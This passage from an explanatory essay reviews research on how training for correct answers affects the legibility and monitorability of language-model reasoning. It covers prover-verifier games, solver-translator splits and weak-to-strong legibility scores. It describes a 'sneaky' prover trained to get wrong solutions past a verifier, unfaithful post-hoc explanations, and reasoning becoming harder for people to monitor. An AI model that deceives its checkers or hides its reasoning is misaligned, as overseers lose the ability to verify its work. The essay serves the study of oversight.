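Mixed text may not be very hard to read, either. Many of the switches were to a single technical term, such as "undefined", which is more precise than its usual Chinese equivalents. Only about 4% of the tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese problems were in another language. Li and colleagues also found that R1 switched languages on more of the Chinese problems than R1-Zero did (27.1% against 10.9%), the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. They think this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling. But R1 had a smaller share of tokens in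 the other language (0.38% against 0.82%), and that share is close to what the language reward measures.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks, and mostly in the reasoning rather than the final answer. This makes sense if training constrains the answer but not the reasoning.

### Human checkers with 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested how easily people could follow a model's written solutions. They trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, which had already learned from human-written mathematics, on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose greatly, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still correct.

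The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones when the original model had written them, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most need to check its work.

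This is good evidence for a version of claim A about written text, since the network and the problems stayed the same and the reward caused the change. But it comes from one set of easy problems, and a checker with ten minutes might have done much better on the longer solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also say they could have stopped training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible.

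### Prover-verifier games

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues made the large model, the prover, write for a much smaller verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much compute. They wanted completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a model like the prover could write.

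In each round of training, the verifier first learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The prover was then trained to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, with rewards for correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added these solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that it learned to catch errors it had missed.

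The helpful prover's reward can reduce accuracy because any solution that doesn't score above the average gets −1, even if it is correct. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −4, which average 0. If the solution that scored 3 is correct, its reward is 3. If the one that scored 1 is wrong, its reward is −1. The last two get −1 whether or not they are correct. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

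Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's. But according to OpenAI, the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% with training for correctness alone.

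Writing for a small verifier model helped people only when the verifier was a suitable size. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute.

A solution can be legible in this sense and still be wrong. In a pilot study with some design flaws, the contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on. The game also doesn't measure faithfulness. A prover could find an answer by one method, write up another, and still get the full reward if the verifier was convinced.

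### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their estimate of the tax was too high, because the same text had to help the model solve the problem and help a reader check the solution. They suggested having one model solve problems and another rewrite the solutions.

Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models on similar problems. They trained a solver for correctness alone and then left it unchanged. They trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a solution that a small verifier would accept, while keeping the solver's final answer.

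| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. Kim and Lee acknowledge that part of the improvement over the ordinary game may have a simpler cause, which is that the prover in that game had no space to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test the translations on people, but they observed that the text generally became shorter and more structured.

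Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker standard than requiring the translation to describe how the solver reached the answer. The translator could write a proof unrelated to the solver's reasoning, and it would still count as faithful if the answers matched. The arrangement therefore avoids the legibility tax partly by accepting a post-hoc explanation. That is fine for checking a mathematical proof, which a reader can judge on its own, but less useful for finding out what the solver did.

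### Legibility to weaker models

If training for correct answers usually makes reasoning less legible, the most accurate models might be the hardest to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave a weaker model increasingly long opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weaker model reached the right answer. If it fails with a quarter or half of the text but succeeds with three quarters or all of it, that text scores 0.5. The score is meant to penalise reasoning that skips steps, such as a response that says only "the answer is 5".

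The reported correlation between a model's accuracy and this score is −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 on the score, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third. Comparing the models' rankings on the two measures gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that rewarding correct answers was responsible.

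The score measures how legible the reasoning is to other models, and people may want something different. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens per problem and repeated themselves a lot. A person with 45 seconds can't use all of that text, though a small model can.

The most recent sign of a decline is in monitorability, which depends on whether the reasoning reveals misbehaviour as well as whether people can follow it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reward may not be the only cause, because Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also changed the architecture to a looped transformer, which passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts Fortune interviewed didn't necessarily think this had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. They were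 more worried that other companies would take the technique further, until models no longer wrote down their reasoning in a form people could read.
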